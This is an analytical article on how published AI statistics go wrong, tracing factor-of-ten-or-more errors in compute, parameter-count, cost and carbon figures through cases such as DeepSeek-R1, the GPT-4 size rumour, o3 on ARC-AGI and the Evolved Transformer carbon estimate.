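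Compute totals published by developers can be wrong too. Some developers measure their operations with a profiler, a program that tries to count them automatically. Epoch AI found that profilers can be very inaccurate, and that some leave out whole types of operation they haven't been programmed to count.

### Guesses that a developer later put to the test

The most direct evidence would come from developers publishing figures that analysts had already estimated. Even a crude disclosure would expose a tenfold error. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) quotes guidance from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of what AI companies disclose, that developers should report training compute to one significant figure. Such rounding changes a number by a factor of 1.5 at most. The two figures may also differ on whether they count recomputation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements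 About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator who reports a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Together, rounding and recomputation could account for a factor of about 2.3.

Such disclosures are rare. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek made it by training an existing model, DeepSeek-V3, further with reinforcement learning, in which the model answers many questions and training strengthens whatever led to the better answers. The paper released with it left out some of the numbers needed to calculate the compute.

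Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* estimated that the main stage of reinforcement learning took 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million, using values from DeepSeek's earlier work where training settings were missing. In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Another version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the missing settings, and heise online's *Deepseek-R1* reported the cost from the *Nature* article.

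| | Epoch's estimate | DeepSeek's figure | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per training step | 1,024 | 32 | 32× too high |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 | 4× too high |
| Training steps | 8,000 | 10,400 | 1.3× too low |
| Answers in total | 524 million | 5.3 million | 98× too high |
| Cost of training R1 from V3 | about $1 million | $294,000 | 3.4× too high |

Epoch AI had correctly identified the numbers of questions and answers as the biggest source of uncertainty in the calculation. Its example of a possible error was a batch of 512 questions instead of 1,024, which would have made the estimate too high by a factor of two. But the number of answers per step was actually wrong by a factor of 128.

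The error in compute also depends on the length of the answers. Epoch AI estimated an average of 4,000 tokens from a chart in the original paper. If that is right, the corrected compute is about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a hundredth of the estimate. The answers may have been longer, but DeepSeek capped them at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and at 65,536 after that. Even if every answer had reached the cap, the model would have generated about 2.1 × 10¹¹ tokens, a tenth of the number in Epoch's estimate. The token count was therefore too high by at least one order of magnitude and possibly two.

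The cost estimate was much closer because a second error partly offset the first. At $2 per chip-hour, the price that Epoch AI used, $294,000 pays for 147,000 hours on DeepSeek's H800 chips. If the chips performed only 6 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time, they ran at less than 1% of their peak speed. Epoch AI had assumed the same utilisation as in V3's original training, about 23%, and had considered 5% unrealistically low. If the answers were longer, both errors would be smaller, but the errors would still partly cancel. Someone who checked only against the published cost would have found an error of half an OOM and missed the much larger error in the compute estimate.

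The mistake would have made little difference to a database entry for R1. The total would include V3's original training, about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and adding the mistaken estimate for reinforcement learning raises that figure by only about a fifth. A hundredfold error like this would matter for a model whose developer used most of the compute on reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek's compute figure for V3, which some readers suspected was too low, held up when Epoch AI checked it. Epoch compared the 2.66 million chip-hours implied by DeepSeek's report with a compute estimate based on parameters and tokens. The two agree if the chips ran at 23% utilisation. That is rather low for a large run, so the chip-hours were, if anything, more than the estimate required.

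Other recent disclosures don't test the estimates because they cover more than final training runs. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on computing for research and development when they prepared to go public. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for only a minority of that spending, which also included experiments.

### Why the known errors are a minimum

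One case isn't enough to estimate a rate, and Epoch AI doesn't seem to publish a list of corrections where we could look for more. Its changelog covers changes to definitions and layout but not to individual entries. Under the older manual, staff who confirmed a mistake replaced the number and closed the comment that had raised it. If they couldn't find the right number, they marked the entry "Wrong", a status added in July 2023 that removed the entry from the view of notable models. Epoch's revision of the Inflection-2.5 figure, described earlier, changed it by a factor of only 1.2.

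Tenfold errors are also hard to spot. The manual instructed reviewers to check whether a model used much more or less compute than others from the same year, but did not require them to repeat all the work behind an entry. Compute varies widely even among models from the same year. In the 2022 dataset, publication date explained 70% of the variation in the logarithm of compute among 98 models from 2010 to 2022. If those models were spread evenly over the period, their compute scattered around the trend with a standard deviation of about 1.5 OOMs.

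A tenfold error moves a point by only two-thirds of a standard deviation. If the scatter around the trend again follows a bell curve, about one in ten entries with a tenfold error would lie more than two standard deviations from the trend, where a reviewer might become suspicious, compared with about one in twenty correct entries. The rest of the errors would look ordinary, and some would move an unusual model closer to the trend, where it would attract less attention than it would with the true figure.

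A reviewer who did want to repeat the work would often lack the information. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined 240 papers that named the chips used, all from leading language-processing conferences. In 148 of them (62%), the passages about hardware gave no running time, number of runs, token count or other clue to how much compute the work took. *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can reproduce published results, needed a compute estimate for each of 100 tasks drawn from papers at a major 2025 conference. Its creators could take only 20 directly from the papers.

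Closed frontier models are harder still to check, and their figures are the ones most likely to be Speculative.

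## Where do wrong parameter counts come from?

The parameter count should be the easiest figure in these datasets to get right, because anyone who has the model file can count the parameters. Training compute is harder because it depends on what happened in a data centre over several months. If a developer hasn't stated the parameter count, Epoch AI adds up the parameters in the layers described in the paper, or loads the model's code and counts them.

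None of this works when a company publishes neither the weights nor the design. OpenAI gave GPT-3's size in 2020 but not GPT-4's in 2023. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) suggests a commercial motive for withholding a model's size. Size largely determines what a model costs to run, so a published count would help outsiders work out the company's costs.

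People can get the count wrong even for a public model, for instance by working it out from the name. Nikolić lists WizardLM-2 8x22B, a sparse (mixture-of-experts) model with eight experts, at 176 billion parameters, which is 8 × 22 billion. Its developers built it on Mixtral 8x22B, which has only 141 billion because the experts share some layers. Nikolić was testing a way to find a model's minimum size, and reported that the minimum was valid for all 16 sparse models tested. But the minimum for WizardLM-2 was 151 billion, which is below the listed count and above the actual one, so an error of only 1.25 times made an invalid minimum look valid.

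### GPT-4 and the 100 trillion parameters

The best-known wrong count comes from an August 2021 Wired article by Will Knight, *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*. The chip company Cerebras had announced hardware that could run a model with 120 trillion parameters, about a hundred times more than the largest models at the time. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, cited conversations with OpenAI when he told Knight that "GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters" and wouldn't be ready for several years.

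The GPT-4 figure called for caution because Feldman was selling machines for models of that size and because the number was round. Cerebras advertised the system as "brain-scale", and Tom's Hardware's *World's Largest Chip Unlocks Brain-Sized AI Models With Cerebras CS-2* compared the system's capacity with the brain's 100 trillion synapses. The figure may be partly based on that comparison, though nobody has shown this.

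A blogger repeated the claim the next month in the headline of a post that drew about 100,000 views, and later described what followed in The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon denied the figure at an online meetup, but asked the audience not to publish what was said there. The blogger didn't post a correction until April 2022. The rumour spread furthest after that, when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and people shared charts of GPT-3 beside an enormous GPT-4. Two of these images got 5 million views on Twitter.

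Around GPT-4's release, the news site Semafor reported that the model had 1 trillion parameters. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *gpt 4 specs 1 trillion parameters* pointed out that the rumoured size was about 100 times larger, or roughly 100 trillion. A leak in July 2023 put the count at about 1.8 trillion. If the leak is right, the rumour was about 55 times too high, or 1.7 orders of magnitude.

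The prediction of 100 trillion parameters was less absurd in 2021 than it looks now. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Training a model with 100 trillion parameters on the same amount of data would have taken about 570 times as much compute, or about four years of growth if training compute increased fivefold each year. But in 2022 DeepMind showed with Chinchilla that developers had been making models too large for their data, and that about 20 tokens per parameter was a better ratio. At that ratio, training a dense model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP. For 100 trillion parameters that is 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, about 57,000 times Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute.

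The same rule can be used in reverse, to estimate parameters from compute. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion used scaling laws and Epoch's compute estimate to guess that GPT-4 had 400 billion parameters. Setting 120N² equal to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP gives about 420 billion. This estimate is less than a quarter of the leaked total, because the rule assumes a dense model and GPT-4 is apparently sparse. It is much closer to the leaked number of active parameters, 280 billion.

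The rumour doesn't appear to have affected the trend data. The AI Index's line is flat near one trillion parameters, and a point at 100 trillion would stand out even on a logarithmic chart. A wrong figure for a smaller model would be much harder to spot.

### CodeFusion and MEDEC

On 26 October 2023, *CodeFusion* (Singh, Cambronero and colleagues, 2023) described a small Microsoft model for writing code. A table comparing it with other systems listed ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 20 billion parameters. Many people had assumed that GPT-3.5 was the same size as GPT-3, nearly nine times the listed figure. The number looked like inside information because Microsoft is OpenAI's closest partner, and a reader on *CodeFusion*'s Hugging Face page passed it on, citing the paper as the source.

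Singh and colleagues withdrew the paper four days after posting it. In their notice, they called the number "inappropriately sourced conjecture" and explained that they had no direct knowledge of the model's size and had relied solely on one article, which they had not cited. The article appeared in Forbes before GPT-4's release. The Korean blogger xdots (2023) noticed that the copy of the paper on Microsoft's website now listed the size as "Unknown".

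The withdrawn figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo may still be right, even though it was badly sourced. Nikolić estimates a model's size from how accurately it predicts the next word in passages from 37 famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, because larger models memorize more of these texts. Nikolić fitted a curve of size against accuracy for 19 dense open models. When each model was left out of the fit in turn, the curve predicted its size to within a factor of two. The estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo is 17 billion parameters, and the withdrawn figure is only 1.2 times higher.

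The estimate would be too low if GPT-3.5 Turbo were sparse. For the sparse models that Nikolić's curve underestimated, the true total was 1.5 to 5 times the estimate. Even at 5 times the estimate, GPT-3.5 Turbo would have 85 billion parameters, about half as many as GPT-3. People who dismissed 20 billion in favour of 175 billion may therefore have replaced a roughly correct figure with one nearly ten times too high.

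Another list of sizes came out of Microsoft a year later. Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024), in *MEDEC*, tested how well language models find mistakes in clinical notes. Their description of the models included these sizes:

- GPT-4: about 1.76 trillion
- o1-preview: about 300 billion
- GPT-4o: about 200 billion
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT: about 175 billion each
- o1-mini: about 100 billion
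- GPT-4o-mini: about 8 billion

Directly below their list of parameter counts, Ben Abacha and colleagues say that companies had not disclosed several of the sizes and that most of the numbers are estimates, included for context. They don't give a source for the estimates. They also label GPT-4o-mini with the version name of the full GPT-4o, so this part of the paper was probably not checked closely. Posts on social media nevertheless presented the list as a leak.

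The best argument against a leak is that two groups at Microsoft gave different sizes for ChatGPT. CodeFusion listed 20 billion parameters and the other group's paper listed 175 billion, so at least one group didn't know the real size. The 175 billion figure is GPT-3's published size, and the 1.76 trillion figure for GPT-4 is close to the one that had circulated since the 2023 leak.

There is no evidence that the MEDEC figures are wildly wrong either. Nikolić estimates that GPT-4o has 139 billion parameters, which would make MEDEC's figure 1.4 times the true one. MEDEC's figure of 8 billion for GPT-4o-mini, probably the most surprising on the list, remains untested.

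### Sizing GPT-5.5 with trivia questions

In April 2026, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a paper by Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, estimated that OpenAI's new GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. The figure spread quickly on Twitter. Unlike the earlier numbers, it was based on a measurement. A network can store only a limited number of facts per parameter, so a model that knows more obscure facts should be larger. Li put together 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of difficulty, fitted a line of score against the logarithm of size for 89 open models, and used the line to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores.

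In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), Benjamin and Lawrence reran the code and described two problems. Li had subtracted a point for each wrong answer, and the code then raised any negative tier score to zero, although the paper said it didn't. Small models more often give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, so the change raised their scores most. This flattened the fitted line of score against model size, so the same difference in score implied a larger difference in size. Ten extra percentage points multiplied the estimated size by 4.8 in the original fit and by 2.3 in the corrected one.

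The other problem was that many questions were flawed. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 as ambiguous or wrong, mostly because they asked about a researcher who shared a name with another. Fixing both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 by a factor of 6.6, to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. They warned readers not to treat 1.5 trillion as a confident estimate, and took the result as evidence that the method depends too much on the analyst's choices.

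When checked against Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion parameters, the original fit estimated 3.1 trillion, which should have raised doubts about the fit. The corrected fit estimates 680 billion.

Li replied that the work had taken about four days with AI agents and that nobody had reviewed it before it was posted. Estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters depending on the scoring rule and the choice of reference models, and Li conceded that the method could not yet estimate the sizes of closed models reliably. The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers and estimates about 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. OpenAI hasn't published the size, so outsiders don't know how wrong the earlier estimate of 9.7 trillion was. It is 2 to 6.6 times the later estimates but falls within the revised paper's 90% range.

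Comparing the revised figures with Nikolić's gives a better idea of how little anyone knows:

| Model | Nikolić | *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, revised | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 866 billion | 1.3 trillion | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.3 | 435 billion | 1.1 trillion | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 139 billion | 390 billion (calculated from its score) | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 163 billion | 1.1 trillion | 7 |
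| GPT-4.1 | 122 billion | 2.2 trillion | 18 |

Two methods published within weeks of each other give parameter counts for GPT-4.1 that differ by more than an order of magnitude. Sparsity could explain part of the gap because it makes Nikolić's estimates too low, but a factor of 5 would not explain all of it. Training that discourages a model from reciting books could also contribute, and Nikolić acknowledges that it would lower the estimate. If OpenAI's models have had such training, the estimate of 17 billion parameters for GPT-3.5 Turbo could also be too low.

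Refusals distort the trivia method in a similar way. The revised paper estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has about 1.3 trillion parameters, Opus 4.7 about 538 billion and Opus 4.8 about 236 billion. Li attributes the drop to the newer models refusing more questions, and treats their estimates as lower bounds. A dataset that omits this caveat would show Anthropic's best models shrinking more than fivefold within four months, which probably didn't happen.

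### Correct counts that don't belong on the same chart

A chart of parameter counts can mislead even if every number on it is right. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is dense, meaning it uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion per token.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | Kimi K3 | Change over two years |
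|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 405 billion | 2.8 trillion | 6.9 times as many |
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 104 billion | About a quarter as many |

A line through the two models' total parameter counts rises by a factor of 2.6 a year, while a line through their active counts halves every year. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but any chart that covers the industry's move from dense to sparse models has the same problem, because the parameter axis measures something different for the newer models than for the older ones.

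Which count to plot depends on what the chart is for. Active parameters determine the training compute per token. Total parameters determine how much memory the model needs, and they also seem to predict its factual knowledge better. Across 41 sparse models in Li's revised paper, the total count explains 67% of the variation in scores on the trivia questions, and the active count explains 41%. Benjamin and Lawrence think this kind of comparison overstates the difference, because the active counts of the models in the original paper fell in a narrow range. When they compared errors in predicted size instead, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 using total counts and 1.69 using active counts.

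Recommendation systems, which choose the videos or products a website shows, differ even more from dense language models. Most of their parameters can be in embedding tables, which are lookup tables like Med-BERT's, with a row of numbers for each user or item.

Suppose a website's prediction system has a table with 128 numbers for each of a billion users and items. The table has 128 billion parameters, which puts the system close to GPT-3 on a chart of parameter counts. If the system looks up 100 rows to make a prediction, it uses 12,800 of those parameters, while GPT-3 uses nearly all of its 175 billion for every token. If the number of users and items grows tenfold, so does the table, and the system moves up the chart by an order of magnitude even though each prediction takes the same amount of arithmetic. Forecasters studying the growth of language models should leave such systems out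 or plot them separately.

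## Which cost and energy figures were wrong by ten times or more?

A cost or energy figure is usually an amount of computation multiplied by another number, such as a price per token, a rental price per chip-hour or the carbon emitted per unit of electricity, so it can be wrong by a factor of ten even if the amount of computation is exactly right.

Critics have said that three well-known figures were wrong by ten times or more: the cost of running OpenAI's o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles, the carbon footprint of a Google experiment, and the cost of training DeepSeek's models. Only the carbon footprint estimate contained a tenfold calculation error. ARC Prize raised its estimate of o3's cost tenfold and later reversed most of the increase. DeepSeek's figures are right for the final training runs, but many readers took them for the whole cost of the models.

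### What o3 cost on ARC-AGI

In December 2024 ARC Prize tested a preview of o3, a reasoning model, on a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the model made 6 attempts at each puzzle in the low-compute setting and 1,024 in the high-compute setting. ARC Prize had the token counts, but OpenAI hadn't announced a price for o3, so ARC Prize borrowed the price of another model:

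cost = millions of tokens × price per million tokens

ARC Prize first estimated that running o3 on the 400 public puzzles at low compute cost $6,677. It has since overwritten that figure, but Willison (2024) recorded it in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. o3 used 111 million tokens on the puzzles, so the estimate works out to $60 per million tokens, which is the price Epoch AI gives for output from o1, the model before o3.

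In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1. Ord (2025), a researcher at Oxford University, explained the reason in a thread on Twitter: OpenAI was charging ten times as much for o1-pro as ARC Prize had assumed for o3, although o3 was the better model. In December 2025 ARC Prize changed the price again, to the $80 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o3-pro. For the 100 puzzles in the semi-private set, which ARC Prize keeps unpublished, the three prices give:

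| Price borrowed from | Price per million tokens | Low compute, per puzzle | High compute, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| o1-pro (March 2025) | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| o3-pro (December 2025) | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

The $200 figure came from ARC Prize. The widely repeated $30,000 for high compute was inferred by others, including Ord and Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*. ARC Prize had only dropped the high-compute result from its chart, which was limited to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Ord took this limit to be per puzzle, which fits the numbers because high compute was under the limit at o1's price and over it at o1-pro's. At the current price, it would be under the limit again.

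If $80 is the right price, the original estimate was a quarter too low, and the March 2025 correction raised it to 7.5 times that price. People who cite o3 as an example of a tenfold underestimate are relying on a correction that ARC Prize has abandoned. But no price is strictly right, because OpenAI never sold the preview. List prices are also a poor guide to what a company spends to run a model. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1 while DeepSeek charged $2.20 for R1, which performs about as well, and attributes most of the difference to OpenAI's markup.

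Dividing each cost in ARC Prize's results table by its token count shows that the latest correction is incomplete:

| Puzzles | Compute | Tokens | Listed cost | Implied price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100) | Low | 33.5 million | $2,680 | $80 |
| Semi-private (100) | High | 5.7 billion | $456,000 | $80 |
| Public (400) | Low | 111 million | $66,772 | $602 |
| Public (400) | High | 9.5 billion | $760,000 | $80 |

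ARC Prize apparently missed a row when it changed the price. The $66,772 is exactly ten times the figure Willison recorded, so it still uses o1-pro's price. At $80 per million tokens, the run would cost $8,880, or $22 per puzzle instead of the $167 in the table. In the table, a public puzzle seems to cost six times as much as a semi-private one, although the model used fewer tokens on it.

On the semi-private puzzles, high compute used 170 times as many tokens as low compute, as expected from 1,024 attempts instead of 6. On the public puzzles, it used only 86 times as many. Either the model wrote much shorter answers in the high-compute public run, or the listed token count is about half the real one. Willison estimated that this run cost $1.15 million by multiplying the low-compute cost of $6,677 by 172, ARC Prize's figure for the difference in compute. At the same price per token, the listed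 tokens would have cost $570,000.

The repricing changed what people concluded about progress. On the original chart of score against cost, o3 seemed to do clearly better than the trend of the o1 models. After the March revision it was barely above that trend, and Ord was less impressed. At $80, the low-compute result moves nearly nine-tenths of the way back to its original position on a logarithmic axis, which removes most of the price-based reason for doubt. Ord also had a reason that doesn't depend on price: OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles, which Ord's thread calls the test set. The revisions also affected ARC Prize's comparison with people, whom it had paid about $5 per puzzle. The estimated cost of o3 at low compute was first 4 times that of a person, then 40 times, and is now about 5 times.

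OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it cost $1.22 per puzzle at low reasoning effort and $2.52 at medium. These figures don't correct the $200, because they are for a different model on a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI had confirmed that the released model differed from the preview and used less computation. The released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium on the original puzzles, compared with 76% for the preview at low compute. It scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2. A dataset that listed both models as "o3" would show the cost per puzzle falling at least 80-fold in a month.

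Borrowed prices are still in use. A footnote to ARC Prize's leaderboard marks one ARC-AGI-2 result as an estimate that uses o1-pro's price.

### The carbon footprint of a Google experiment

*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated the carbon emissions from a neural architecture search, in which a program trains thousands of candidate designs to find a better one. Google researchers had used the search to find the Evolved Transformer, a more efficient version of the Transformer. The paper put the search's emissions at 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide (284 metric tons), about five times what an average car emits in its lifetime, including fuel.

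They calculated this in four steps:

1. Google's researchers had reported that the search took 979 million training steps.
2. The large version of the Transformer had taken 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on eight P100 chips. At that speed, the search would take 274,120 hours on eight chips.
3. The eight chips and the computers around them draw 1,515 watts, and an average data centre uses another 58% for cooling and other overheads. The total comes to 656,347 kilowatt-hours.
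4. Electricity in the United States produced 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour on average.

The mistake is in the second step. To save time and money, Google's researchers had tested the candidates on a small proxy task. They used the smaller version of the Transformer and processed an eighth as much data at each training step, so each candidate needed one chip instead of eight.

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, recalculated the emissions and got 3.2 tons, 88 times less. The factor breaks down as follows:

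| Change | Factor | Emissions after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Strubell and colleagues' estimate | | 284 tons |
| One chip instead of eight | 8 | 35.5 tons |
| Smaller version of the Transformer | 2.3 | 15.2 tons |
| Google's own TPU v2 chips instead of P100s | 3.3 | 4.6 tons |
| Google's data centre instead of an average one | 1.4 | 3.2 tons |

Cleaner electricity made almost no difference, because the search ran in Georgia, where the electricity was about as carbon-intensive as the national average.

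The first two changes correct a misunderstanding of the experiment, and the last two account for the advantage of Google's equipment. Strubell and colleagues said they had estimated emissions for P100 chips in an average data centre because Google hadn't published the power use of its own chips. For that scenario, their figure was 18.7 times (1.3 orders of magnitude) too high. The usual "88 times" (1.9 orders of magnitude) also includes the last two changes.

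The factor of 18.7 may itself be somewhat too large. Strubell and colleagues' power figure implies 189 watts per P100, but Patterson and colleagues measured 296 watts when training the large Transformer, partly because they counted more of the surrounding equipment. At 296 watts, the search would have emitted about 24 tons in an average data centre, making the original estimate 12 times too high for that scenario.

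Patterson and most of the other authors worked at Google, and they included the people who had run the search, so they had better information but also an interest in a low number. Outsiders can check the factor of 18.7 because it uses only published training settings, but the rest depends partly on Google's internal measurements. Patterson and colleagues didn't blame the original authors much. They conceded that the details of the search were scattered across Google's paper, and they thanked Strubell for suggestions.

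Strubell and colleagues' own results table contained a strong sign of the error. Its P100 estimate for the search amounts to 2.2 million chip-hours, while its TPU v2 estimate is 32,623 hours, almost exactly the 32,633 that Patterson and colleagues later used. The P100 figure is 67 times as large, but the TPU v2 is only about four times as fast as the P100 at this kind of work, so the two rows could not both describe the same search. The table's cost estimates also differed, at $0.9 million to $3.2 million for the P100s and $44,000 to $147,000 for the TPU v2.

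### From 88 times to 120,000 times

The largest errors came from readers of the 2019 study. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) found that more than 1,000 papers had cited the study as a source on the emissions of machine learning. Some mistook the emissions of the search, which Google ran once, for the emissions produced each time someone trains the resulting model. The mistake was easy to make because the study's summary table listed the search under the heading "Training one model (GPU)".

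Patterson and colleagues calculated that training the medium-sized Evolved Transformer took 120 chip-hours, cost $40 and emitted 2.4 kilograms. Anyone who used 284 tons for this was therefore too high by a factor of about 120,000, or five orders of magnitude. Their figures allow this to be split into three parts:

- The estimate for the search was 88 times too high.
- The search used about 250 times as much electricity as one training run.
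- The electricity for the training run counts as 5.4 times cleaner, because Patterson and colleagues placed it in a data centre in Iowa and gave Google credit for the wind power it buys there.

The last part is a choice of accounting method. Without the credit, the training run emits 14.3 kilograms and the misreading is off by a factor of about 20,000. Most of that error comes from confusing a search with a training run.

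Forecasters also used the figure. In 2021 Neil Thompson and colleagues warned in *IEEE Spectrum* that training a future, more accurate model would cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month. Patterson and colleagues object that this extrapolation, which they trace to the 2019 study, also ignored improvements in hardware and algorithms.

The correction has spread more slowly, although some researchers adopted it at once. *Primer* (2021), which describes a later architecture search at Google, estimated 2.06 tons for its own search by adjusting the 3.2 tons for chip time, data centre and electricity. *Hugging Carbon* cites both sides in its review of earlier work, but it presents the 2021 paper as a study of how data centres and the energy mix affect emissions and doesn't mention the factor of 88.

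Patterson and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3 in 2020 emitted 552 tons. By coincidence, the "five cars" figure of 284 tons was therefore too low by a factor of only two as a rough estimate for training a very large language model that year.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million and $294,000

The DeepSeek figures needed no such correction, because the company had said what they covered. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives this breakdown for V3:

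| Stage | Hours on H800 chips | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, and the text below the table says that the total excludes earlier research and experiments. The total also excludes salaries.

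DeepSeek calculated the $294,000 for R1 in the same way. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, 512 H800 chips ran for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental first version, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Preparing example answers took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, which cost $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour. These three items account for the whole sum, so it must exclude DeepSeek's preparatory experiments with a smaller model on A100 chips.

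R1 is V3 with further training, so its $294,000 comes on top of V3's $5.6 million. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* made this clear, but some other coverage didn't. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek* presented $294,000 and 512 chips as what it took to train the model, and CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* compared the sum with much higher figures for American rivals. The final training runs for V3 and R1 together cost $5.87 million, so a reader who took $294,000 as the cost of training R1 from scratch underestimated it by a factor of 20, or 1.3 orders of magnitude, before counting any experiments.

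Scientific American puts the training costs of DeepSeek's rivals at tens of millions of dollars. Taking that as $20 million to $90 million, the $294,000 figure makes DeepSeek look 70 to 300 times cheaper, while $5.87 million makes it 3 to 15 times cheaper.

Critics also made the opposite comparison, between a single training run and everything the company owns. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, called the $6 million headline wrong and likened it to taking one item on a product's list of parts for the cost of the product. They estimated DeepSeek's spending as follows:

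| Estimate | Amount | Compared with V3's $5.576 million |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware spending over the company's history | Over $500 million | Over 90 times |
| Operating costs of its computing clusters | $944 million | 170 times |
| Total spending on servers | About $1.6 billion | 290 times |

DeepSeek shares its chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, and the two use them for trading, research and serving customers as well as training, so these amounts are not the cost of V3. Patel and colleagues think the two had about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. V3's final training run took only 1.6% of the chip-hours that this many chips provide in a year, so we should expect a gap of two orders of magnitude between the cost of the run and the cost of the company's hardware. The gap isn't evidence that DeepSeek understated the cost of the run, and Epoch AI found the reported chip-hours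 plausible when it checked them.

DeepSeek's figures have also led to a real unit error. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), which describes an automated system for checking AI-written research reports, includes the statement that V3 cost about $5.6 million and took "2,788M" chip-hours. DeepSeek's figure was 2.788M, so the quoted number is 1,000 times too high. Dividing the cost by the quoted chip-hours exposes the mistake, since it implies a rental price of a fifth of a cent per chip-hour.

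The system marked the statement as wrong, and a human reviewer agreed. But the system's explanation called the $5.6 million a community estimate that wasn't in DeepSeek's paper. The paper gives $5.576 million in a table on training costs, and the reviewer didn't correct the explanation.

### What "training cost" can mean

DeepSeek priced its chip-hours at a rental rate, but the $40 million estimate for GPT-4's training run uses a different method. Cottier and colleagues, who calculated it, distinguish four ways of counting the cost of a model:

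- **Cloud price** is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the price of renting a chip for an hour. DeepSeek's figures are of this kind.
- **Amortised cost** is the value that the hardware loses during the training run, plus electricity.
- **Acquisition cost** is the price of buying all the chips used in the run, with their servers and network.
- **Development cost** covers the experiments, failed attempts and later adjustments as well as the final run, and adds the pay of the research staff.

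Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses value at a rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, because newer chips offer more computation for the same money. For a run much shorter than a year, this gives:

amortised hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10. A new chip that costs $30,000, including its share of the server and network, would lose about $1.10 in value for every hour of training. If it rents for $2 an hour, the cloud price is nearly twice the amortised hardware cost. Cottier and colleagues also found that cloud prices gave costs about twice as high on average. They consider the cloud price an overestimate for large developers, which usually own their hardware or rent it under private agreements.

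The ratio of acquisition cost to amortised cost is higher for shorter runs. A two-month run on new chips uses up about 5% of their value, so buying the chips costs 19 times as much as the run. For a one-month run, the ratio is 37. The ratio is also higher for older chips, because they have already lost part of their value before the run starts. If GPT-4's chips had been on the market for two years and ran for 95 days, the formula gives a ratio of 23 excluding electricity, close to the 20 in Cottier and colleagues' estimates.

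For GPT-4, the measures compare as follows:

| Measure | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and electricity, final run | $40 million |
| Cloud price, final run | About $80 million (at the average ratio of two) |
| Amortised hardware, whole development | $90 million |
| Acquisition of the hardware | $800 million |

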